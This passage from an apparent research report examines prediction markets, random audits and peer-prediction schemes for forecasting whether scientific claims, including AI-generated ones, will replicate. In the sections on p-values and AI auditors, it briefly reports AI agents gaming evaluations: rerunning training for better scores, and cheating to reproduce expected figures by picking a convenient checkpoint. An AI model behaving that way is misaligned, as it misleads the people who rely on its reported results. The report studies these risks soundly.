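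Schimmack had earlier proposed an even simpler rule for psychology, which is to bet that nothing will replicate. This rule would have been correct for 63% of the findings in Dreber and colleagues' market but barely half of those in the pooled data, because it works only where most findings fail. The p-value rule is a more serious challenge because it helps distinguish findings that are likely to replicate from those that are not.

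Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, built a more refined version. They begin with the test statistics from a whole field, each of which measures an estimated effect in units of its own standard error. From these they estimate how large the true effects in that field tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. The chance that a given finding will replicate is then an average over all the true effects that could have produced its p-value:

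r(p) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)] φ(c − z) π(z) dz ÷ ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz

Here z is the true effect in standard errors, π(z) is how common effects of that size are (counting positive and negative ones equally), and c is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The term in square brackets is the chance that a replication of the same size would be significant if the true effect were z, and the other terms give more weight to the effects that best explain the original result.

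Vu and Faridani adjusted this formula for the sample sizes that the replicators actually used, and compared it with market prices on 70 findings. The model's Brier score was 0.216 and the market's was 0.220. The model did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), tied in psychology and did worse on the experiments from *Science* and *Nature* (0.217 against 0.190). The overall gap is trivial, even though the model used none of what traders might have known about the subject, the authors or earlier attempts at replication.

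Traders may still add information that p-values lack. In Schimmack's analysis, the market's forecast and the p-value rule each helped to predict outcomes after accounting for the other, so combining them should work better than using either alone. This has proved difficult in practice. Replication Markets opened its SCORE contracts at prices calculated from p-values, so traders had only to improve on them. Charles Twardy, who led the project, commented under *Prediction Markets of Replicability* that in the interim results the starting prices were "doing as well or better" than the market. He was puzzled that crowds, p-values and crude word-counting models all reached about 70% accuracy, apparently from different information, yet no combination had done better. More elaborate programs are not an obvious solution. None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective, and *Human-AI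 Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) found that the benefit of adding people to a market of programs varied by field.

### Bets on COVID-19 preprints

AI research systems produce papers quickly and often without peer review. The closest human equivalent in this literature is the wave of preprints (papers posted online before review) from the first months of the pandemic. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* covers 100 claims from preprints posted between March and May 2020, on subjects such as conspiracy beliefs and social distancing. SCORE researchers tried to replicate 35 of the claims, and 29 of those replications had large enough samples to count. Nineteen of the 29 claims (66%) held up, a higher share than in any of the early projects, despite the lack of review.

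| Method | Claims right, out of 29 | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price, from the p-value | 22 | 0.47 |
| Closing market price | 20 | 0.41 |
| Average survey answer | 21 | 0.49 |
| Five top-ranked survey forecasters | 22 | 0.41 |
| Saying "yes" to every claim | 19 | none |

Trading made the forecasts slightly worse. The difference is only two claims, so it may well be due to chance, but it matches Twardy's interim report from the main programme. The closing prices were right about only one more claim than a forecaster who said yes to every claim would have been.

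The project also ran repliCATS discussion groups for 98 experienced participants, who had published eight papers on average, and 88 beginners, who were undergraduates at an American university. The organisers had predicted that the experienced participants would be more accurate. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% of claims correctly and the beginners 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure of accuracy. Neither previous work on replication nor scores on a statistics quiz predicted who would do well.

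But the experienced groups agreed more with the market. Across all 100 claims, their judgements had a correlation of 0.68 with the closing prices, compared with 0.35 for the beginners. The experienced groups' correlation with the replication results was only about 0.25. People with research training seem to notice the same features of a paper, and those features seem to predict replication less well than the agreement would suggest, which is a concern for anyone who treats expert consensus as a sign of accuracy.

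The comparison may be unfair to experts, since few participants of either kind knew the subjects of the papers, which could be as narrow as COVID-19 humour among Italians during lockdown. Also, 13 of the 29 replications used existing data from another source, and both kinds of group found these harder to predict at first. On replications with new data, the experienced groups were right 72% of the time and the beginners 63%.

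### Why forecasters expect too many successes

In most projects, traders expected more findings to hold up than actually did. The table below draws on *Predicting replicability*, *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the COVID-19 study and Chandrashekar and colleagues. Its last column gives the better of two blanket guesses, that every finding would hold up or that none would. A forecaster could not have known in advance which guess would be better.

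| Findings | Number | Held up | Average price | Market right | Survey right | Blanket guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics (2016) | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| *Science* and *Nature* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| Many Labs 2, psychology (2019) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| New social science hypotheses (2021) | 22 | 27% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
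| COVID-19 preprints (2025) | 29 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Classic studies (2026) | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

Part of the explanation is probably the winner's curse, the tendency of statistically significant results to overstate the true effect. Suppose a true effect is exactly as large as one standard error. A study will find it significant only if chance raises the estimate to at least 1.96 standard errors, nearly double its true size, which happens about 17% of the time. A replication of the same size also has about a 17% chance of success, and one with four times the sample has only about a 52% chance.

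This effect is strongest for results that only just reach significance. If an estimate with a p-value of 0.05 were exactly right, a same-sized replication would succeed half the time. Vu and Faridani estimate the actual rate at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for the *Science* and *Nature* experiments. They stress that most of these failures don't mean the original claim was false, since a small real effect can easily miss significance the second time. Their model accounts for the winner's curse, and its forecasts showed no clear bias on the same findings where market prices were too high, so traders seem to allow too little for the curse.

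Weak replications also seem to matter. In the 2015 and 2016 projects, replicators chose samples that gave them about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If the true effect is half that size, the chance falls to about 37%. In the 2018 project, replicators who failed at first kept collecting data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the published one. The COVID-19 team did the same when it collected new data. In the table, the average price was close to the share of claims that replicated only in these two projects. Some of the traders' optimism in the other projects may have been about the strength of the test rather than the claims.

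The evidence on whether forecasts are more accurate when replications are high-powered is mixed. Many Labs 2 had very large samples and its prices were still too high, though it also required a p-value below 0.0001 for a successful replication. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports 84% accuracy on 25 claims with high-powered replications, and suggests that the strength of the replications may partly explain this. But SCORE's forecasters were only 73% and 68% accurate against high-powered replications.

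When forecasters look at a single paper with a plausible story and a significant result, they may also forget how often such papers fail to replicate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes a survey in which SCORE participants estimated replication rates for whole disciplines. Their average for psychology was 42%, between the 38% and 46% that the two early psychology projects had found. Yet market prices on individual findings in those projects had averaged 56% and 64%. The comparison is imperfect because the SCORE participants could have read about the earlier failures.

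Even experienced researchers can be bad at predicting replications. The COVID-19 study describes an earlier survey in which experts predicted whether replications of five cancer experiments on mice would find a significant effect. The experts had written about 90 papers each on average, but they were right only 30% of the time, and none of the five experiments replicated.

Subtracting the average past error from every price works only if the new claims come from a source whose base rate is similar to that of the old one. The average error in the pooled data was 14 points, and subtracting that from the COVID-19 prices would have increased their average error from about 4 points to about 18.

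### Would these results carry over to AI-made claims?

The project with the worst results is in one way the closest to the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose, where critics bet on an idea before any experiment. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, traders bet on 22 new hypotheses about how groups innovate in an online game. There was no original study, so traders had no p-value to go on. The closing prices were right about 11 of the 22. Averaging the prices over the second half of trading raised their correlation with outcomes from 0.31 to 0.48, but 22 hypotheses are too few to be conclusive. The paper also mentions an earlier survey in which researchers predicted the effect sizes of new experiments well, with a correlation of 0.71, so people can have some skill at this task. But good results from markets on replications don't show that a market can price an untested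 idea accurately.

Even when an AI research system has run its experiment, traders lack some of the clues that a human paper offers, such as whether the author is careful or has a record of results that fail to replicate. This may matter little, since Vu and Faridani's model had no information about authors and did as well as traders who could look them up. A system that writes a thousand papers can also build up a record much faster than a person can, provided somebody checks enough of the papers and the developer doesn't replace the system before the record is long enough to be useful.

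The unknown base rate is a bigger problem. Average prices in the table stayed between 56% and 75% while the share of findings that held up ranged from 27% to 66%, so a group of forecasters facing unfamiliar claims will probably start around 60%. If only 22% of an AI system's claims hold up, a forecaster who says 60% every time has a Brier score of about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Forecasters who can tell stronger claims from weaker ones could score better, but their forecasts would still mislead anyone who took the probabilities literally.

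It is also unclear whether enough people would trade. In the four early markets, each contract had 76 trades on average, and 90% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69. SCORE's first round had fewer than six trades per claim. At 69 trades each, a thousand papers would need 69,000 trades, about nine times as many as the early markets had in total. With few trades, prices will stay close to the operator's opening price, so an operator who based that price on p-values would mostly be paying for forecasts that repeat the p-value rule.

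AI-written prose may remove another clue. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* examined 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics and found that a paper's wording helped predict whether it would replicate, even after allowing for other facts about the article and its authors. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which tend to be higher for convincing text. A model may therefore describe a weak result as fluently as a strong one. A forecasting program could perhaps learn new warning signs from AI-written papers, but only after people had tested many of them, and the signs might change with the next model.

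The p-value rule is vulnerable too. It worked on papers by people who could run only a limited number of analyses. If a system tries 20 unrelated, worthless ideas and reports only the best result, there is about a 10% chance that its p-value is below 0.005. With 500 ideas, the chance is 92%. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments in six days, and Epoch AI caught two models rerunning their training to try to get a better score. Vu and Faridani's formula corrects for journals publishing only significant results, but not for authors altering the p-value itself. Many machine-learning papers don't report a p-value at all. A rule for AI-made claims would have to count the attempts, which means reading the system's logs as well as its paper.

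AI-made claims could be easier to forecast in one respect. Twardy, in a blog post about *Predicting replicability*, argued that forecasters should be able to reach 80–90% accuracy, and that they fell short partly because the early markets were one-off events with no feedback. Traders bet once, waited months or years for the replications, and never got to apply what they had learned. A laboratory can rerun many computational experiments within days, so traders could see where they went wrong before pricing the next batch. They would also learn what share of the system's claims usually replicate, which they couldn't learn by reading the claims carefully.

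## Settling bets by checking a random few claims

Traders can only collect their winnings, or learn from their mistakes, if somebody checks the claims. Few funders could afford to replicate all thousand papers from a project like the one in Zurich. The simplest solution is for the operator to audit a small random share of the claims, by replication or some other check, and pay out only on those. It can refund the bets on the rest, and can also raise the payments on the audited claims to make up for the missing ones.

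### Refunding the unaudited bets

Suppose an operator runs markets on 1,000 papers, closes them, picks 20 at random to check, and returns all the stakes on the other 980. A trader who thinks a paper's claim has an 80% chance of holding should still push its price to 80%. Her bet only matters if that paper is picked, and then she is in the same position as in an ordinary market. Checking only 2% of the papers shrinks the expected profit from every bet by the same factor, so her best bet stays the same.

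But she has much less reason to read the paper, so her bet will probably be a guess, even though she has no reason to lie. In the earlier LMSR example, with b = 100 and an opening price of 50%, she expected to make about $19 by moving the price to 80%. With a 2% audit rate, she expects to make only 39 cents, or 13 cents an hour if reading the paper takes three hours.

Also paying traders according to how their answers compare with one another's may not reduce the number of random checks needed to make honesty the best policy. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares schemes that combine both kinds of payment with one that pays on random checks alone. Under fairly natural conditions, the combined schemes needed at least as many checks.

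The case for refunds also depends on the draw being independent of the bets. If traders can guess which claims the operator will audit, they will study those and neglect the rest, as Liu and colleagues warned when they designed the SCORE markets. The operator should therefore run the draw after trading closes.

The draw must also be independent of whether the claims are true, which is harder to arrange. Suppose critics volunteer to test papers they distrust, so that 10% of the claims that would fail get an audit, but only 2% of those that would hold. A trader who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of holding should push its price down to 32%, because that is the chance that it holds if somebody audits it. Anyone who reads the price as the chance that the claim is sound will greatly underestimate that chance.

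SCORE's replicators had a milder version of this problem. They drew papers at random, but each replication then needed money and willing researchers with the right expertise. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology's share of the sample grew, while education's and political science's shrank. Nobody knows whether the papers that dropped out were more or less likely to replicate. An operator can reduce this risk by confirming that every claim is testable before opening the market, and by finishing every audit it starts.

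### Multiplying the payments

The alternative is to divide all payments on an audited claim by the probability of an audit. At a 2% audit rate, that multiplies them by 50. The trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% now gains $2,350 instead of $47.0 if the claim passes its audit, and loses $4,580 instead of $91.6 if it fails. Her expected profit is

0.02 × (0.8 × $2,350 − 0.2 × $4,580) = $19

which is what she would expect if the operator audited everything. Liu and colleagues proposed this design for SCORE, with a flat 5% chance of audit as their simplest example. When every claim has the same chance, it is arithmetically identical to refunding the unaudited bets and making b 50 times larger.

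Auditing only a random 2% of claims doesn't change the trader's expected winnings, but it makes her actual winnings vary much more. On each claim, she has a 98% chance of neither winning nor losing, a 1.6% chance of winning $2,350 and a 0.4% chance of losing $4,580. If she bets on 50 claims, there is a 36% chance that the lottery picks none of them. Her expected winnings reach twice their standard deviation after about 33 bets like this one if every claim is audited, but only after about 1,850 if 2% are.

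She also needs a large deposit, because the operator must be sure she can pay if she loses. Fifty such bets would tie up $229,000. The operator can return most of that on the day trading closes by holding the draw at once, but she still needs to have the money to begin with. Most people also dislike this much risk, so they would bet less than they should in theory, and the price would not fully reflect what they believe.

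The operator could avoid large deposits by selling contracts at their ordinary price, keeping the money from unaudited claims and paying $50 instead of $1 on each winning contract. The trader would then pay $91.6 for a 1.6% chance of collecting $6,930. Her expected profit would still be $19, but she would have a 98.4% chance of losing everything she paid, and the operator could owe $6,930 on a claim for which it took in less than $100.

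Random audits save money on replications but not on the subsidy. In the version with deposits, the operator can lose up to $3,466 on each audited claim, or $69,300 on 20 of them, the same as if it had audited all thousand at the ordinary scale. Paying properly for careful reading would also require unreasonably large stakes. For the trader to expect $150 for her three hours, the operator would have to raise b so far that she risked $35,600 on a single claim.

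### Letting prices choose the audits

If every claim has the same chance of being audited, most audits go to claims that nobody was worried about. Auditing the claims that traders doubt seems more sensible, but it creates a decision market, in which prices help determine an action. Traders may then distort prices to control which claims the operator checks.

Suppose the operator can afford one audit and will check whichever of two claims has the lower price. Claim X trades at 30% and claim Y at 50%. A trader agrees with the price of X, but she has read Y closely and thinks it has an 80% chance of holding. If she only moves Y to 80%, the operator audits X and refunds her bet on Y, so she earns nothing for her work. She therefore also buys X until it reaches 85%. Y now has the lower price and gets the audit, and she expects to make her $19. The operator refunds her bet on X, so the false price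 costs her nothing. Unless somebody corrects that price before the market closes, readers will see 85% beside a claim she thinks is probably wrong. A company could use the same trick to keep its own system's papers from being audited.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proved that no payment formula can remove this problem unless every option keeps some chance of selection. Suppose the operator will never audit claim X at some set of final prices. Two traders who disagree only about X then face the same payments whatever they report, so no formula can make both strictly prefer to report their own beliefs.

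They also proved that a small chance of an audit is enough, provided the operator divides payments by that chance. Suppose the higher-priced claim keeps a 5% chance of audit, so its payments are multiplied by 20. The trader now expects $19 from her honest bet on Y, whichever claim the operator is more likely to audit. Pushing X from 30% to 85% would cost her $77 on average, so she does better to leave X's price alone.

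The operator's possible loss grows without limit as the chance of audit shrinks. With b = 100, the operator could lose $1,386 on one claim if the chance is 5%, and $69,300 if it is 0.1%. The proof also rests on the same assumptions about traders as the LMSR's reward for honesty, so it does not cover a company that wants to protect its papers.

Chen and colleagues were unsure whether anyone would believe an operator who promised to choose at random. In their example, a manager runs a market on which of two developers will finish a project on time, and must then sometimes hire the one the market expects to be late. They call this "simply not credible behavior". The objection is much weaker for audits. A random audit takes one replication and is useful because an operator who checked only low-priced claims would never find out if the high-priced ones were failing too. According to *Securities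 Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact odds, and only need to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

If even that is too random, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking traders to forecast a proxy for the outcome, so the organiser can simply choose the best option. For research claims, the proxy could be an automated check that takes little compute and that the operator runs on every paper.

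### A trial with 41 online experiments

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried the idea on 41 social science experiments that *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. All 41 were run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In November 2021, 162 researchers and doctoral students each received the equivalent of $50 to trade with for two weeks. They made 4,412 trades through an LMSR.

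The traders knew in advance that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. A winning contract on any of the 24 studies at the extremes paid one token. Each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so a winning contract on either of the two drawn paid 17/2, or 8.5, tokens. Contracts on the other 15 paid nothing.

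| Group | Replicated | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 10 (83%) | 87% |
| 12 lowest-priced | 4 (33%) | 30% |
| 2 drawn at random | 0 | not given |

A gap of 50 percentage points would be very useful to a funder, but with groups this small it is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.036), and Holzmeister and colleagues call it "suggestive". The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, lower than the 0.67 they had expected. Even that probably overstates the market's accuracy, because nearly all the replicated studies came from the extremes, where traders were surest. The 17 studies in the middle, which a funder would find hardest to judge, produced only two results.

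A survey would have served almost as well. The same people had estimated each study's chances before trading, and their average answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes and 0.90 with the market prices. The Brier scores were 0.19 for the market and 0.20 for the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that simple polls may be the more practical way to choose what to replicate. The trial also doesn't show that multiplying payments by 8.5 made anyone more honest, because there was no comparison market without the multiplier.

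The team paid the traders only after it finished the last replication in October 2023, almost two years after trading closed.

They replicated the claims with the highest and lowest prices to get the clearest test of the market. A funder would probably choose differently. One who wants to find false claims should audit the lowest-priced ones, plus at least one drawn at random, while one who wants to learn as much as possible should audit claims priced near 50%. If a price is well calibrated and the audit is perfect, checking a claim at price p removes an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. For AI-made papers, it would also make sense to audit claims more often when other people are about to build on them. This doesn't weaken the incentives as long as every claim has some chance of being audited and the payments account for that chance.

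### Thirteen definitions of success

Settling bets this way assumes that an audit produces a clear verdict. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied thirteen criteria to SCORE's replications, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. Some criteria applied to only part of the sample, but most of the spread comes from differences in what they measure.

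The most generous criterion is whether the original and new data, pooled together, show a significant effect. Every original result was positive, so each claim starts with an advantage. The strictest is whether the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can easily fail that test if it is half or twice its published size. The usual criterion, a significant effect in the same direction, gave a success rate of 49.3%. The criteria also often disagreed about individual papers, and correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.20 to 0.98.

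The choice of criterion can reverse a market's apparent success. Holzmeister and colleagues also judged their replications by whether the new effect fell within the range predicted from the original study. This changed nine individual verdicts but barely changed the overall success rate, which was 15 of 26 instead of 14. By this criterion, only six of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with nine of the 12 lowest-priced. This is partly because the predicted range for a small, imprecise study is so wide that almost any replication will fall inside it. It would be unfair to call the traders wrong, since they had bet on statistical significance. But someone who took a price of 87% to mean that the published effect was about the right size would have been misled.

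A contract can deal with this by stating its criterion, but it can do little about flaws that the original study and the audit share. If a bug in an AI system's code leaks the test answers into the training data, anyone who reruns that code will get the same inflated score, and the contract will pay out.

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, make a more radical objection. No replication is exact, because the participants, equipment and procedures always differ a little, so each version of an experiment has its own chance of success. They measure how much these chances vary with a number ρ, which is 0 when all replications are equivalent. If a whole series of m replications shares one such version, it carries only as much information as

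m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

exact replications. At ρ = 0.10, SCORE's 274 replications are worth about ten. At ρ = 0.15, even 50 replications can't reliably distinguish a finding that replicates 80% of the time on average from one that replicates 20% of the time.

These figures assume that the whole series shares one version, and Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that real projects don't work like that. In their model of separate teams making separate choices, 274 replications count as 274. They object to real projects because a single yes-or-no verdict per study can't reveal how much the chances vary. Traders can still bet sensibly on whether one competent team will get a significant result, and the price is then an average over the teams that might have run the test. But this variation makes one failed audit weak evidence against a claim and a poor reason to penalise the system that made it.

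### Could AI agents do the audits?

If audits were cheap enough, the operator could check every claim and would need neither refunds nor multiplied payments. Human replications are expensive. Those in Holzmeister and colleagues' trial averaged 1,018 participants, each paid at least $1, so they cost about $1,000 apiece before researchers' pay. If an AI agent could audit a paper for $20, auditing all thousand Zurich papers would cost about as much as 20 of those replications.

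In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built an agent, Faraday, for a similar job. Faraday is a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent. They tested it on 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. In each task, Faraday receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to rerun the experiment and redraw the figure. It gets 60 minutes and one-seventh of a high-end processor, so it often has to shrink the experiment. An AI judge scores the attempt from 0 to 1. On papers from scientific fields outside its training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks.

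But Falck and colleagues warn that a result isn't necessarily wrong because Faraday fails to replicate it. Faraday failed to replicate several results that they were confident were sound, and they do not claim that any of its failures points to a problem with the original paper. They also found that every agent did worse on more recent papers, perhaps because the models had seen less about them in training and because newer experiments need more computing power. This may also be a problem for an agent auditing AI-made claims, since it would work only on new papers.

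The marking is uncertain too. When Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank the same attempts, the AI judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.30 with one another. The test was hard because it used the tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most.

Wrongly passing a false claim may be the more serious risk. The judge's marking scheme rewards matching the original figure and supporting the paper's claim, so an agent that honestly found the claim false could lose marks. Other agents in the study cheated to get the expected figure. One steered a neural network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show it. Faraday cheated less, and in one case it stopped its own coding agent from building a network by hand instead of training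 it. But the test had no set of claims known to be false, so it didn't measure how many false claims Faraday would pass.

AI auditors are also much better suited to some fields than others. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents can get a paper's published results from its own data and code, which it calls a "minimal but necessary" standard. This test only reruns the original analysis, while a replication needs new data. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, found that agents could design and run computational experiments well but struggled to find that data. A low price is also worth little if the audits are inaccurate. In *PaperRepro* (2026), an older agent cost $1.20 per paper to grade the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale, and it graded 10.7% of them correctly.

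Still, a cheap and unreliable audit of every claim could motivate traders better than a good audit of a few. Suppose half of all claims are sound. An AI auditor passes 80% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones, while a human replication passes 90% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones. The market's opening price reflects these rates, but after reading about a particular claim, a trader thinks it has an 80% chance of being sound. With b = 100, she expects to make about $13.40 if a human replication is certain, but only 27 cents if there is a 2% chance of one and bets are refunded otherwise. If the AI auditor checks every claim, she expects to make about $4.70.

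The drawback is that she would then be paid to predict the auditor. If it tends to pass papers with tidy code, she should buy those, whether or not she believes them. A single auditor also tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes Buzbas and Devezer's pessimistic model more realistic. If one agent's habits create a correlation (ρ) of 0.10 between its verdicts, 1,000 AI audits provide about as much information about a system's overall reliability as ten independent ones. The problem would probably be worse if the same model had written the papers.

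So the operator would still need some human replications, drawn at random from the claims the AI had audited, to measure how often the AI is wrong. Twenty replications would give only a rough estimate. If ten of the 20 claims were sound, an estimate that the AI passes 80% of sound claims would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 100 replications, half of them successful, the standard error would fall to about 6 points. The operator could also sell two contracts on each paper, one that pays on the AI's verdict and one that pays on a human replication if the lottery picks that paper. A price gap wider than the two tests' usual pass rates explain would show which of the AI's verdicts the traders distrust.

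## Settling bets by comparing traders with one another

Random audits need someone to check a few claims, but some claims can't be checked or would take decades to check. For example, no experiment can prove that no signal from inside a model will ever work. An operator can still pay people to assess such a claim and base the payments on how their reports compare with one another, which economists call peer prediction. The main difficulty is rewarding someone who knows something the others don't.

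The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing with one another. Suppose the operator asks readers whether a paper is sound and pays each one $1 if her answer matches that of another reader chosen at random. Suppose also that the paper's code has a bug that nine in ten readers miss. If the others answer honestly, a reader who finds the bug expects to earn 10 cents by reporting it and 90 cents by saying the paper is sound, so she has a reason to hide it.

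In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people when nobody can verify their answers. He traces payment for agreement to a 2004 computer game in which two players earned rewards for giving a picture the same label. In his example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably can't identify the species. The less specific answer may be good enough for labelling pictures, but the point of paying people to read a research paper is to learn what most readers would miss.

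### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

A reader who finds a bug still expects most other readers to miss it, but she has more reason to expect others to find it than a reader who found nothing. Suppose one paper in five has a hidden bug that makes its claim unsound. Each reader of such a paper has a 10% chance of finding the bug, and each reader of a sound paper has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking she has found one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who finds a bug should think there is a 71% chance that it is real and a 7.4% chance that any other given reader will report one too. A reader who finds nothing should think there is a 2.7% chance that any other given reader will report a bug.

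Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser used this difference in 2005. In their scheme, each reader reports "bug" or "no bug". The operator converts her answer into a forecast of the chance that another reader will report a bug, which is 7.4% if she reported one and 2.7% if she didn't, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. A reader who found the bug believes the chance is 7.4%, so she expects a better score if she reports it.

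The reward for honesty is small when flaws are hard to find. In the example, honesty improves a trader's expected Brier score by only 0.0023, so the operator would have to pay about $440 per point to make it worth an extra dollar. The operator also needs to know all three probabilities in the example, and nobody is likely to know them for a new AI research system.

Readers can also earn more by all giving the same answer. If everyone always reports "no bug", each gets a Brier score of 0.0007, far better than the average of 0.027 when everyone is honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version of this game over many rounds. They quickly began to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while workers who received a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment's setup favoured the flat fee, however, because honesty took no effort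 and the game was easy to manipulate. Later schemes ask each reader about several papers and penalise her according to how often her answers match other people's answers about different papers, so saying "no bug" every time earns nothing.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the operator to know the probabilities. Each reader gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

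ln(sₖ/gₖ) + α Σⱼ sⱼ ln(yⱼ/sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the share of readers who gave answer k, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions, with yⱼ being her own prediction for answer j. The operator chooses the weight α, which must be positive.

Suppose a large crowd reads a paper that has a bug, and 10% of them report it. Those who found it predicted that 7.4% of readers would report a bug, and the rest predicted 2.7%, which gives a geometric mean of 2.95%. The first term of the score is then ln(0.10/0.0295), or 1.22, for readers who reported the bug and −0.07 for those who didn't. If the paper were sound, only 1% would report a bug, and their first term would be −0.99. A reader who thinks she has found a bug doesn't know whether it is real, but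 she expects this term to average 0.59 if she reports it and −0.05 if she doesn't. The scheme can therefore pay a small minority for disagreeing with everyone else.

The formula needs many readers per paper, and they must all start with the same beliefs. Honesty earns a reader the most only if the others are honest too. As with peer prediction, readers can earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers. Lehmann also found that most experiments hadn't really tested the formula. The researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the scoring worked. This reassurance made people more honest, but it might have worked as well with any formula. In one study of energy prices, experts who predicted a moderate or a very large rise in the oil price scored well, while those who predicted something in between got a negative score. Lehmann takes this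 as a sign that the formula's assumptions didn't hold.

### Scoring people against an estimate of the truth

Another approach is to estimate the truth from everyone's answers and then correct for the estimate's mistakes. Liu and colleagues used such a method, called surrogate scoring rules, for SCORE's surveys. The method uses all the participants' forecasts on many claims to estimate which claims hold and how often those estimates are wrong. A forecaster's score on a claim is then

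- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the estimate is that the claim holds
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the estimate is that it fails

S₁ is the Brier score her forecast would get if the claim held, and S₀ is the score it would get if the claim failed. The estimate is wrong with probability e₀ when the claim fails and e₁ when it holds.

For example, suppose both error rates are 20% and she forecasts 70%, so S₁ is 0.09 and S₀ is 0.49. She scores −0.043 if the estimate is that the claim holds and 0.623 if the estimate is that it fails. If the claim actually holds, her average score is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623, or 0.09, the Brier score a perfect check would have given her.

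The organisers used these scores to award monthly prizes, and participation rose. They also combined the forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better surrogate scores, and the results correlated strongly with market prices. This is only weak evidence of accuracy, since the forecasts and prices came from the same pool of participants. Lehmann describes a more convincing test by Wang and colleagues (2021), who ranked forecasters in old datasets by surrogate scores and four similar methods. Keeping only the top 10% of forecasters slightly improved the combined forecast in many of the datasets.

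The method can identify people who are usually right, but it may still penalise someone who is right about an unusual paper, because the error rates are averages over many claims. If nine readers in ten miss a bug, the method will almost certainly estimate that the claim holds. Lower scores are better, and with the error rates above, a reader who found the bug and forecast 20% would score 0.84, while one who missed it and forecast 80% would score −0.16. The reader who found the bug has good reason to expect this, so she could improve her score on this paper by hiding what she found.

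Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is easier to explain to participants. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. Colluding is probably harder for a group than for a pair, and a median is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who each worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for predicting the outcome accurately, and some earned more for accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters" (people with an excellent forecasting record). The third group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group's. They were slightly less accurate than those of the group paid on outcomes, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The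 third group also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the group paid on outcomes.

Lehmann points out that this was an easier test than having two similar groups predict each other. The participants probably trusted the superforecasters' judgement more than their own, so researching the real answer was a sensible way to predict what the superforecasters would say. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were right.

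A median also poorly rewards a reader who finds a flaw that most others miss. If one reader in ten in the other group finds the flaw too, that group's median will still be the forecast of someone who missed it. She does best to forecast as if there were no flaw, unless the readers in each group discuss the paper first.

### How a self-resolving market works

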